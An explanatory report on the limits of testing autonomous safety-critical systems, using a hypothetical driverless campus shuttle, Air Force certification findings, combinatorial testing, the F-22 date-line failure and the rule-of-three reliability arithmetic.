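# Why autonomous safety-critical systems cannot be tested exhaustively, and how hazard and risk analysis takes over

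## Testing, hazards and risk: the background

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or destroy valuable property. Examples include flight controls, pacemakers, weapons and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Its builders must show that it is fit to operate before they release it, and test results usually make up much of the evidence. An autonomous system chooses its own actions in a changing environment without step-by-step human commands. A driverless car or a pilotless aircraft can meet far more situations than its makers could stage, so they cannot test it exhaustively, which would mean running it on every input and internal condition it could meet. Engineers therefore also rely on hazard analysis, a systematic search for the conditions in which a system could do harm and for their causes, and on risk assessment, in which they rate each danger and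 decide whether to accept it.

### What autonomy adds

Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* calls a system safety-critical if its failure could have consequences that people find unacceptable. This includes a compiler when the program it produces flies an aircraft, and the software that structural engineers use for bridge calculations. *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military equipment, reserves the term for items whose mishaps fall into the two most severe classes, which include death and permanent disability. Both definitions depend on how bad a failure could be, not how likely it is, so a flight computer that has never failed is still safety-critical.

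Many of these machines have had a person nearby to deal with the unexpected. An autopilot holds a heading, for example, and the pilot takes over when something unusual happens, using training that covers much of what the autopilot's designers left out. Ebert and Weyrich (2019) distinguish automated systems, which carry out a sequence of actions that engineers planned in advance, from autonomous systems, which choose their own actions to reach a goal. An autonomous system has to respond to unusual events itself.

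*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land on its own. Its designers can specify that it must return, but they cannot list every cable, rock face and worker it might meet on the way back. Farrell and colleagues observe that autonomy makes behaviour harder to predict in safety-critical and mission-critical applications.

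### A driverless shuttle

The example from here on is an invented driverless shuttle that takes passengers around a university campus on a fixed route, at no more than 25 km/h. Cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, supply the raw data. A perception component turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a person 15 metres ahead and a parked van on the left. This component is a neural network that engineers trained on labelled recordings, so its behaviour comes from that training rather than from hand-written rules. A planner uses the list to decide whether to carry on, slow down or stop, and the brakes carry out the decision.

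Whether the shuttle can stop in time depends on how early its perception component reports a person. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 6.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second, a moderate rate chosen with standing passengers in mind, it stops after about 11.5 metres. If the perception component reports a person at 15 metres, the shuttle stops before reaching them. If the report comes only at 8 metres, the shuttle will hit the person unless it brakes harder or the person moves, even though the brakes may be working perfectly.

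The short route and low speed are typical. Farrell and colleagues find that most deployed autonomous systems run under tight constraints on their surroundings, the people they interact with, or both. Engineers call these stated limits the operating domain. The limits reduce the number of situations to test, but there are still too many to test them all. Even a slow shuttle on a familiar loop will eventually meet low sun on wet asphalt, or a student pushing a wardrobe across the road on a trolley.

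The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), distinguishes learned AI, which is trained and then fixed before use, from learning AI, which can keep changing in operation. The shuttle's perception component is learned AI, which simplifies the rest of this report. Its engineers freeze the network at release, so test results still apply to the software in use, at least until the next update.

### Checking a machine with a fixed specification

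Engineers gain confidence in a conventional machine through testing, verification, validation and certification, terms that people often use loosely. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the real need. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the system may operate.

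Suppose the specification for an aircraft control computer sets how far and how quickly the elevator on the tail should move for each airspeed and position of the pilot's control column. Engineers validate this table when they check, by analysis and with pilots in simulators, that an aircraft following it is controllable. They verify the software when they check that the code reproduces the table. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) divides verification of airborne software into review, analysis and test. The tests are meant to demonstrate that the software satisfies its requirements and, with high confidence, that errors which could lead to unacceptable failures have been removed.

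In *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby describes safety analysis as starting with the whole aircraft, working down through its functions and subsystems, and ending at the requirements for each subsystem. Developers must then implement those requirements correctly. DO-178B, the guidelines Rushby discusses (since replaced by DO-178C), covers this later work, which Rushby describes as "about correctness, not safety". The aircraft's safety therefore depends on whether the people who wrote the requirements identified the right hazards. Certification comes at the end and gives assurance to society at large, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011).

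The hardware also adds protection. Knight gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose primary flight control system has three separate channels, each with three lanes. The lanes in a channel use different processors and compilers, so a defect in one compiler should not disable every lane at once.

Testing works best when engineers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Even with conventional software, they sometimes cannot. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. It had more than 650 microprocessors and over 70,000 lines of code, and Knight recounts that it passed only 48 per cent of its test cases. The reports counted the rest as failures, although for many of them nobody could determine whether the system had passed.

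The shuttle's perception component is the hardest to specify. Engineers can specify the brakes much as they would an elevator, and the planner to a fair extent. But no one can define what a person looks like in terms of pixel values, which is why engineers trained a network to do the job. Farrell and colleagues note that nearly all verification needs a specification to check against, and they list even defining properties such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an open problem for systems that learn. Testers can still label a photograph and check whether the network agrees, but the result covers only that photograph. The FAA has a related worry, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. Normal practice assumes a designer who can readily explain every aspect of the design, and with AI there may be no such designer.

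### From fault to harm

Safety engineers distinguish several steps between a defect and an injury. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines the terms for what happens inside the machine. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure. For effects outside the machine, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

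A cracked solder joint in the shuttle's wheel-speed sensor is a fault, which lies dormant until vibration opens the crack. The stored speed then drops to 15 km/h while the shuttle is travelling at 25 km/h, and this wrong value is an error. At 15 km/h the shuttle would need only about 5 metres to stop, so the planner orders braking far too late. The late command is a failure. The shuttle now could not stop in time for someone in its path, which is a hazard. On an empty road no one is hurt, but if a person is crossing, the shuttle strikes them, and their injury is the harm. The risk combines how severe the injury could be with how likely it is.

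ISO/IEC define a hazard as any potential source of harm, which would include even the shuttle's weight. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines it more narrowly as a system state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with worst-case conditions in the environment. The open-source community Eclipse has adopted the handbook's definition. This narrower sense is more useful here because the designers control the shuttle but not who steps into the road.

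ISO/IEC list three components of the likelihood in a risk: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the sensor fault, these are roughly how many people cross the route, how often the joint opens while the shuttle is running, and whether a pedestrian has time to get out of the way. A campus can therefore lower the risk by moving its main crossing away from the route, even if the solder joint is unchanged.

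The chain from fault to harm can mislead, because a hazard can arise without a broken part. According to Thomas (2018), the software on a Lufthansa Airbus A320 did exactly what its designers had intended when the aircraft ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The software blocked the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft on the ground, until it registered a landing, because reversers that deploy in the air are dangerous. Thomas gives the conditions for a landing as a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed in a crosswind on a wet runway, touching down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the water. The pilots could not override the block, and the reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire.

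Leveson (2026) generalises from such cases in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Leveson argues that software does not wear out, and that most software-related losses today come from errors in the requirements, either wrong assumptions about the controlled system or conditions that nobody provided for. The word "most" deserves some caution, because Leveson supports it with a 1992 study by Lutz and an earlier book of Leveson's own. There is no doubt that such errors cause losses, and Avižienis and colleagues allow for them too. They would still call the event at Warsaw a failure, because by their definition a service also fails when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

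The shuttle could have the same kind of problem. Steam rises from a heating vent, the lidar returns look like a solid object, and the planner brakes hard, as the specification requires for a solid object at close range. A standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist, although no component has failed.

### Three different claims

People who vouch for a machine tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that it passed its tests, that it has been proved to meet its specification, and that its risk is acceptably low.

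Test results show how a system behaved on particular runs. If the shuttle stops correctly at 5,000 staged crossings, its engineers know how that version behaved on those occasions and may infer something about similar ones, but they can't assume it will behave the same way under different conditions. On 26 October 1992, the London ambulance service switched all at once from manual dispatch to a computer system. Knight recounts that the system worked at first but became essentially non-operational as demand grew during the day. Its correct dispatching under a light load was poor evidence of how it would perform under a heavy one.

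A proof that a system meets its specification covers more than testing can, because it applies to every case its assumptions admit, including cases nobody ran. Engineers might prove that the planner always orders the brakes on in time for a stationary object reported at 12 metres or more, provided that the speed reading is right and the brakes perform as the planner expects. The proof would not help a person the perception component had missed. A proof also cannot correct a faulty specification. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements omitted it, and the engines cut out 40 metres above the surface. A proof that the software met those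 requirements could still have been valid.

The claim that the shuttle operates among the people on the campus at an acceptably low risk includes a value judgement. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. These definitions can give different answers, since an official may accept a risk that the public would refuse. Under either definition, something can still go wrong. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from all hazards, so they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

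A shuttle can pass every test and have a formally verified planner, yet still be too dangerous to run. It can also fail a minor test, such as one of how the cabin lights dim, and still carry an acceptable risk. Anyone who claims that the risk is acceptable therefore has to argue for that directly. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, together with its evidence, a safety case.

For the aircraft control computer, the three claims are fairly closely linked. Analysts derive the requirements from the dangers they have found, engineers verify the code against those requirements, and a pilot handles much of what these steps miss. The shuttle has no pilot, and its most important component has no complete specification. However many tests it undergoes, they will cover only a small part of its possible states, where a state is one complete combination of inputs and internal conditions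 at a given moment. Justifying its operation therefore requires more than test results.

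## The Air Force finding of 2010 and the counting argument behind it

In May 2010 Werner Dahm, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the service's leaders that nobody could certify a highly autonomous system with existing methods. He reached this conclusion in *Technology Horizons* (2010), a nine-month study of the research the Air Force would need over the next two decades. The opinions in the study are formally Dahm's own and not the service's official position, but Pentagon planners were still quoting them five years later.

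### What Dahm concluded

Dahm chiefly recommended that the Air Force use far more autonomy in almost everything it does. This would save on staff, by far the largest operating cost Dahm considered, and let the service act faster than an opponent who plans at human speed. The study discussed testing as the obstacle to this wider use of autonomy.

Dahm called highly adaptive machines "near-infinite state systems". They can receive so many different inputs that testers could try only an "insignificantly small fraction" of them. Dahm concluded that such systems were "inherently unverifiable by today's methods" and that, in all but comparatively trivial uses, their operation was "uncertifiable". Dahm thought better methods might take a decade or more to develop.

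Dahm believed engineers could already build machines with very high levels of autonomy, but they lacked a way to detect the mistakes they made in building them. Without it, only fairly low levels of autonomy would get through certification. Dahm feared that this would favour opponents. A country that did not insist on certification could field weapons with more autonomy sooner, because designing them is easy compared with developing methods to verify them.

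Dahm offered this as a possibility and named no country that had done it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2012 that the United States' own fielded autonomous technology had bypassed formal testing because of the pressing demands of recent wars. Skipping certification also creates risks for the state that does it, since a weapon that misidentifies its target endangers the troops who launched it.

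The study set four "grand challenges" for researchers, the second of which concerned trust in autonomous decisions. It called for verification and validation methods that could provide "asymptotic inferential assessments of confidence levels" over a system's state space, the set of all its possible states. Engineers would run a sample of cases and infer from it how far to trust the system in all the others, and the estimate would settle as the sample grew. Dahm wanted a demonstration in 2017, in a realistic copy of an air operations centre. Software would take over some or all of the decisions in battle management, deployment planning and logistics, using recorded or realistic data, some of it corrupted. Researchers would compare its decisions with those of human operators, and their calculated level of trust with the results. The second comparison is a good check on any such method, because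 a system given 99 per cent confidence should fail about once in a hundred times.

A method that infers from a sample does not cover every state. The study called for new methods and did not propose that the Air Force accept the risk in untested states. Dahm kept to this position in August 2010, when he told a symposium that engineers could not verify a near-infinite system in the way they "have historically done" (Mayer, 2010, *Chief Scientist describes future technology*).

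Dahm went further in an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons* (2011), after leaving the post. He said that testing each possibility by "brute force" was "out of the question". Designers would have to build software that could test itself quickly and comprehensively, and the authorities would need a new standard for when a system counts as verified. Dahm thought the task would become much easier if people accepted "a tiny amount of risk", but he did not say how small that risk should be or how to demonstrate that a system met the limit.

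### Working the count

Dahm gave no figure for "near-infinite", but *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) gives one for a hypothetical control system with 20 sensors, each of which can show 10 values. Two sensors have 100 combinations of values, three have 1,000, and all 20 have 10^20.

The campus shuttle could easily face the same number of cases. A tester could describe an encounter with a pedestrian using 20 parameters, such as the shuttle's speed, the person's distance, speed, direction, height and clothing, the height and bearing of the sun, the rain, the wetness of the road, the dirt on the lens and the number of parked vans. With 10 values for each parameter, there are 10^20 possible encounters. A computer simulating a million of them per second would need more than 3 million years. The 5,000 staged crossings mentioned earlier would cover one case in 20 million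 billion.

Faster computers help very little, because a machine ten times as fast can cover only one more parameter in the same time. Ten values per parameter also make a coarse grid. If the tester varies the person's distance in steps of 5 metres, the grid has a case at 10 metres, where the shuttle travelling at 25 km/h cannot stop in time, and one at 15 metres, where it can. It has no case between them, although the outcome changes at about 11.5 metres.

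The figure of 10^20 counts only the opening positions of an encounter, which then unfolds over time. Suppose the planner chooses ten times a second whether to carry on, slow down or stop. In ten seconds it makes 100 choices, so there are 3^100 possible sequences, or about 5 x 10^47. Many differ in harmless ways, such as braking a tenth of a second earlier. But the order can matter a great deal, because a pedestrian who sees the shuttle slow down may step out just as it speeds up again. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), a plan for research on testing autonomous systems, describes this interaction as a feedback loop that makes the state space explode. Because people respond to what the machine does, a tester cannot write down their movements in advance.

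The shuttle's internal state multiplies the number again. Two identical street scenes can lead to different decisions if, in one of them, the shuttle has just restarted and has no record of a child who walked behind a van three seconds earlier. Ten independent yes-or-no items in its memory multiply every count by 1,024.

The learned perception component adds another difficulty because it receives pixels instead of a list of 20 parameters. The number of possible black-and-white pictures with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness has about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless speckle, but each of the 10^20 encounters still corresponds to an enormous number of slightly different pictures, and nobody can confirm by inspecting the network that it will treat them all alike. Retraining the network may change its behaviour anywhere, including in cases the old version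 passed, so engineers can rerun the old tests but cannot assume that the old results still hold.

The count also leaves out the difficulty of deciding what the correct output is for each test, which came up at Sizewell B. Testers call this the oracle problem, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that 1,000 test inputs are of little help to anyone who cannot solve it. The shuttle's testers face it whenever a plastic bag blows across the road, because they have to decide what the shuttle should have done.

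### What a large number does not prove

The counting argument shows that nobody can test such a system exhaustively, but this does not rule out certifying it. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years, yet people trust computers to add. Engineers know how the circuit works and that it applies the same rule to each column of digits, so they can infer from a modest number of tests how it will handle the remaining inputs.

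The Department of Defense's strategy overstates what past testing achieved when it describes testing all possible states and ranges of inputs as "standard practice" that autonomy has made unachievable. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a longer guide with the same title as their article, call exhaustive testing impossible for real-world software of any kind. Authorities have certified conventional flight software for decades without it, by combining tests with review and analysis of the design.

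A random sample of the shuttle's real encounters, even a tiny fraction of them, can support an estimate of how often it fails, provided that the sample reflects the mix it will meet in service. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people can estimate the views of 50 million voters, and it would be hardly any more accurate if there were only 5 million. But the shuttle must fail very rarely, and confirming such a low failure rate by sampling takes an impractical number of test hours.

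Dahm's conclusion therefore needs a second premise, that results from the tested states are poor evidence about the untested ones. This premise is false for the shuttle's brakes, because engineers understand the physics and can interpolate between tests at 20 and 25 km/h. It is much more plausible for the shuttle's perception network. A few hundred tests can therefore cover one part of a machine well when even a billion would not cover another.

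### The F-22 at the date line

Even well-tested conventional software can fail under conditions nobody tested. In February 2007 the Air Force sent its newest fighter, the F-22, on its first overseas deployment, from Hawaii to Okinawa, Japan. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) describes how the navigation and communications systems went dead several hours into the flight. The pilots tried to reboot them without success, and tanker aircraft escorted the fighters back to Hawaii. FlightGlobal reported that 12 fighters turned back. They flew to Japan about a week later, after a software fix.

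According to iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash*, retired Air Force general Don Shepperd told CNN that the aircraft's systems crashed as it crossed the International Date Line, and that the fuel systems also failed. The reported trigger was the change of longitude from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east. A program that subtracts one of these readings from the other calculates a change of almost 360 degrees, although the aircraft has moved only about a kilometre. This mechanism is plausible, but the Air Force never confirmed it. When reporters asked about the date line, the Air Force acknowledged only a software problem involving the navigation system. Its own news story, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), does not mention the date line either.

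Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's director of operational testing until 2005, told Government Executive that with software as complex as the F-22's "it's almost impossible to thoroughly test everything". The Air Force had tested the aircraft extensively in the late 1990s at Edwards and Nellis, bases in California and Nevada that are thousands of kilometres from the date line. If Shepperd's account is right, an unusual value in the navigation data also disabled systems unrelated to navigation. Testers who examine each system separately can easily miss such an interaction.

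One simulated flight across the date line would probably have revealed the fault, but nobody thought to include one, so the size of the state space was not really why testing missed it. The F-22's pilots could follow a tanker home by eye in good weather, but an uncrewed aircraft with the same fault would have needed another way to recover.

### Covering the space with fewer tests

Software testers have long known that they cannot try everything, so they have developed ways to test fewer cases. One way is to divide inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and test one member of each. If the shuttle's tester sorts the 10 values of each parameter into three groups, such as near, medium and far, the total falls from 10^20 cases to about 3.5 billion. A simulator running a million cases a second would finish in an hour, but a real test track running one case a minute would take more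 than 6,000 years.

This grouping is safe only if the system treats all the members of a group alike. An engineer can often check this in hand-written code, because the program contains a line that compares the distance with 12 metres, and the groups can follow that boundary. A neural network has no such line, so the tester has to rely on judgement to define a category such as "person in a dark coat", and the network may respond differently to navy blue and black coats.

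Combinatorial testing goes further by not trying to cover every complete combination. In its most common form, testers choose a set of cases in which every pair of values for any two parameters appears at least once. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, and with 10 values each there are 19,000 pairs of values to cover. Each test sets every parameter and so covers 190 of them, which means at least 100 tests are needed. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker give a figure of 180. The same approach works for triples and larger sets. In their smallest example, 13 tests cover every triple of values among ten yes-or-no parameters, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

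The table shows the effect for 20 parameters. For pairs, triples and sets of four, the figures without "at least" are the sizes of test sets that Kuhn and colleagues report. The other figures are theoretical minimums, and real test sets are larger.

| Tests needed to cover | 5 values per parameter | 10 values per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | about 9.5 x 10^13 | 10^20 |
| Every pair of values | at least 25 | 180 |
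| Every triple | 444 | at least 1,000 |
| Every set of four | 3,019 | at least 10,000 |
| Every set of six | at least 15,625 | at least 1,000,000 |

The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the parameter sets but slowly with the number of parameters. When each parameter has five values, going from 20 parameters to 30 raises the number of tests for sets of four by only 24 per cent, to 3,749. The method therefore avoids most of the combinatorial explosion, provided that small sets are enough.

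Evidence that they are enough comes from studies of past failures. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. In the NASA database, a single value triggered 67 per cent of the failures. Including pairs of values raised the total to 93 per cent, and including triples raised it to 98 per cent. The totals for the other three also rose quickly, reaching 100 per cent with sets of four to six values.

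In a separate experiment, Kuhn and colleagues tested 41 faulty versions, prepared by other researchers, of a module from an airliner's collision-avoidance system. Tests covering every pair of parameter values exposed 53 per cent of the faults, and tests covering every set of five exposed all of them. The tests for all set sizes from two to six totalled 17,000 and ran in a few minutes. The result is good, but the problem was fairly easy because the module had 12 parameters with few values each. That gave 460,800 combinations, few enough to test exhaustively.

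Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that testing only pairs of values may miss 10 to 40 per cent of a system's bugs, or more. Suppose the shuttle overlooks a pedestrian only when the sun is low, the road is wet, the lens is dirty, the coat is dark and the person is running. If each condition is one of ten possible values, the dangerous combination makes up one case in 100,000, and a set of 180 tests has roughly one chance in 550 of including it. A large enough set would catch it, but nobody can know in advance how large that is. The studies of past failures found none that required more than six factors to combine, but none of the software they examined was a learned perception system.

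The method also covers only the parameters and values that the testers list. If their list for the F-22 had contained ten longitudes, all in the continental United States, testing every pair, or even every combination, would have missed the date line. For continuous quantities such as distance, the tester must again choose groups of values and rely on the assumption that this involves. A test set of opening positions also does not cover sequences of events, although the 2010 guide includes similar arrays for the order in which events occur.

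NIST is cautious about what these methods can do for autonomy. Its *Autonomous Systems Assurance* calls existing coverage measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the problems. Traditional measures record how much of a program's code the tests have run, which means little for a neural network because nearly every calculation runs on every input. NIST suggests instead measuring how many combinations of input conditions the tests have covered, and thinks this may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested adequately. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) says only that ideas from combinatorial testing "can add confidence". For the shuttle, a measure of combinations covered could show that no test had included a wheelchair user in the rain, but not that the shuttle would recognise one.

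### What the Pentagon did with the finding

The Department of Defense's strategy of May 2015 quoted and adopted Dahm's diagnosis. Its working group listed "State-Space Explosion" first among the challenges, followed by unpredictable environments, harmful behaviour that emerges from interactions between systems, and communication between people and machines. To deal with the explosion, the group proposed changing how systems are verified rather than testing more. It wanted engineers to begin verification with the requirements and early designs, collect evidence throughout development, and put bounds around learning software so that the military could deploy it "without full, exhaustive testing". It also wanted structured arguments that the remaining risk was acceptable. In the group's view, officials must still decide whether to accept a risk and authorize operation, using test results as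 evidence.

A month later Mica Endsley, by then chief scientist of the US Air Force, repeated the counting argument in its *Autonomous Horizons* (2015). She wrote that there are too many states and combinations of states to test each one, and that it will be hard to tell where the boundaries of safe behaviour lie. She also judged the existing methods generally insufficient for software that learns. If the software is frozen after training, it stays consistent but may be unable to cope when the world changes. If it keeps learning, two aircraft of the same type can come to behave differently.

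In Endsley's answer, airmen would work in teams with autonomous systems and decide when to use them, based partly on how well the system could be verified and how risky the operation was. The Department of Defense's group was more doubtful. It noted that certification often assumes a human operator can make up for a machine's weaknesses, and expected that assumption to become less safe as machines grew more complex and lost contact with their operators for longer. Both views can be right for different missions, because an airman can supervise a surveillance flight that lasts hours but not a reaction that takes milliseconds.

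The second volume of *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) gives a different reason why testing is not enough. Safety engineers limit how probable each hazard may be, and testing alone cannot confirm that a system meets a very low limit. For physical parts, they avoid this problem with redundancy. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 1,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million flights, so engineers only need to test each pump to the one-in-1,000 rate. Two copies of the same software do not fail independently, because a mistake in the logic affects both under the same conditions. Engineers must then rely on testing, which Zacharias and colleagues call "intractable".

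This argument is stronger than the one from 2010 because it would hold even if there were few enough states to sample comfortably. Zacharias and colleagues recommended combining formal proof, better simulation, monitors that override a system in operation (as automatic ground-collision avoidance does), and assurance cases, which are much like safety cases. They expected interacting complex systems to produce surprises that nobody could trace to a single cause, and they wanted arguments that engineers could revise as these appeared. In 2019, two years after Dahm's target date for the demonstration, they wrote that testing autonomous systems would still require significant advances in several areas.

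Pentagon weapons policy is more general than these technical documents. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023, requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing for autonomous weapons, but it does not specify how many cases the tests must cover.

### Testing uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is now flying the kind of machine Dahm had in mind, uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft that accompany piloted fighters. The first two types are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril, and their flight tests have proceeded in stages.

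Losey (2025) reported in October 2025, in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, that Anduril stressed its aircraft flew semiautonomously on its first test flight. A year later, an F-22 pilot gave one of Anduril's aircraft high-level directives in flight but did not fly it by remote control, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The Air Force also chose a large exercise, Emerald Flag, to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft, which Trevithick (2026) described as a completely new opportunity in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*. Four of the aircraft are in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

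In the most recent step, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay over the Mojave Desert, as *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December. The missile was real, but the target was digital and the airspace secluded, so a mistake would have put few people at risk.

These flights add one new element at a time and keep a person in charge of the larger decisions, which is a sensible way to find gross errors cheaply. They do not come close to sampling the conditions of an air war, and they can't be meant to. They provide much less evidence about how the aircraft would behave against an enemy who jams its radio links, imitates friendly aircraft and changes tactics after the first day.

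### What self-driving cars suggest about weapons

Armed forces rarely publish their failures, so researchers have looked for evidence elsewhere. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) uses crashes that US companies must report to the road safety regulator. It sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. Half involved possible false detections, in which the car braked hard for an obstacle that was not there and was hit from behind. Another 33 per cent involved unexpected actions by other people, 10 per cent missed detections, and 7 per cent bad plans.

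According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the two smaller groups, and the causes of the other 83 per cent became known when the cars drove on real roads. If so, the most important parameters were missing from the developers' lists, much as longitude may have been missing from the list for the F-22. Simulating more combinations of the listed parameters would not have revealed the missing ones. Cummings concludes that simulation alone cannot make any system that learns from data ready for use, and urges governments to build physical test ranges for military AI and to agree on standard tests.

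The figures are shares of crashes and do not measure how often the cars crash. The label "possible" also matters, because an outsider cannot always tell whether a car braked for a phantom or for something real. Cummings notes that researchers had long known that such cars can detect obstacles that do not exist, so driving on public roads may have revealed only how often this fault would end in a collision. Cummings also argues that generative AI is unfit for weapons, but part of the evidence is GPT-4's poor spatial reasoning, and a model from 2023 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

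The main recommendation still holds despite these objections, although weapons will benefit from it less than cars have. Developers of driverless cars can learn from ordinary traffic, where new situations arise every day, mostly at low speeds, whereas weapons operate in their real environment only in war. Tests on a range can show that desert dust interferes with a sensor, but the people who play the enemy there share the designers' training and many of their assumptions. Cummings adds that weapons move too fast for a person to oversee them the way remote staff oversee driverless cars, so more checking has to happen before use.

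### Which parts of the finding still hold

Dahm's arithmetic is still sound, and no advance in computing will change that. His view that systems are harder to verify than to build also seems to have held up well, since the documents of 2015 and 2019 repeat it closely. The fear about adversaries remains a reasonable guess, but Dahm's study offers little evidence for it.

The claim that autonomous systems cannot be certified outside trivial uses has held up worst. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through San Francisco, a nontrivial use even if Cummings is right that remote staff still help them out of difficulty. Nobody has tested those cars in more than a tiny fraction of their states. Regulators let them operate within stated limits, require manufacturers to report crashes, and can demand recalls, as when Waymo had to correct cars that kept driving around stopped school buses.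 The authorities have in effect accepted some risk, as Dahm suggested in the interview but not in the study.

Whether the risk is low enough for certification depends on how low a failure rate the authority requires and how much of the evidence for it can come from trials. A combat aircraft that has to choose its own targets would face a stricter requirement than a taxi that can pull over and wait for help, and "uncertifiable" may still be close to the truth for such an aircraft.

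## How much safety failure-free operation can demonstrate

A statistician can estimate how often the campus shuttle fails from a sample of its 10^20 possible encounters. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many failures the statistician observes. But safety-critical systems have to fail so rarely that a test of any practical length will probably record no failures, and zero failures is consistent with many different failure rates.

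### The rule of three

If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and t hours of operation are divided into n short intervals, its chance of getting through one interval without a failure is about 1 - rt/n. Its chance of getting through all of them is about (1 - rt/n)^n, which approaches exp(-rt) as the intervals shrink. A machine that fails once in 1,000 hours on average therefore has a 37 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, so such a run is weak evidence that a machine fails less often than that. The same machine has only a 5 per cent chance of running for 3,000 hours without failing.

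To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below r per hour, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate r would complete it only one time in 20. If the rate is constant, the probability of running for t hours without failing is exp(-rt). Setting this to 0.05 gives t = 2.996/r, or about 3/r, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence the run has to last 4.6/r hours, and for 50 per cent only 0.7/r. If the system fails once during the test, the 95 per cent claim requires 4.7/r hours of testing instead of 3/r, and if it fails twice, 6.3/r.

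Aviation authorities ask that a failure that could destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours by the rule of three, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand. The US road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and a driverless car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it does better.

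The rule assumes a constant failure rate, so the count starts again when engineers change the system. It also assumes that test conditions match those in service and that somebody notices every failure. If the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian who then happens to step back, the log may contain no record of the failure.

### Ten billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli in 1993, applied this reasoning to flight software. Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 during a ten-hour mission. This is ten times as strict as 10^-9 per hour and corresponds to an average of one failure in 10^10 hours. A tester with one unit would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units running at once the wait would still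 be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten units.

These figures are optimistic, because a test that stops at the first failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Demonstrating the rate with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long, even if nothing failed.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. In the first, engineers test a program until it fails, fix the fault, and repeat, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate. They use this curve, called a reliability growth model, to predict how reliable the latest version is without testing it for long. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth.

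For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the mission requirement is a failure rate of 2.8 x 10^-15 per input. If the curve keeps its shape, the engineers reach this level after removing 23 bugs. But each bug is harder to find than the last because it causes failures less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates all assume that a curve fitted to a few early bugs still holds at failure rates billions of times lower, which nobody can check.

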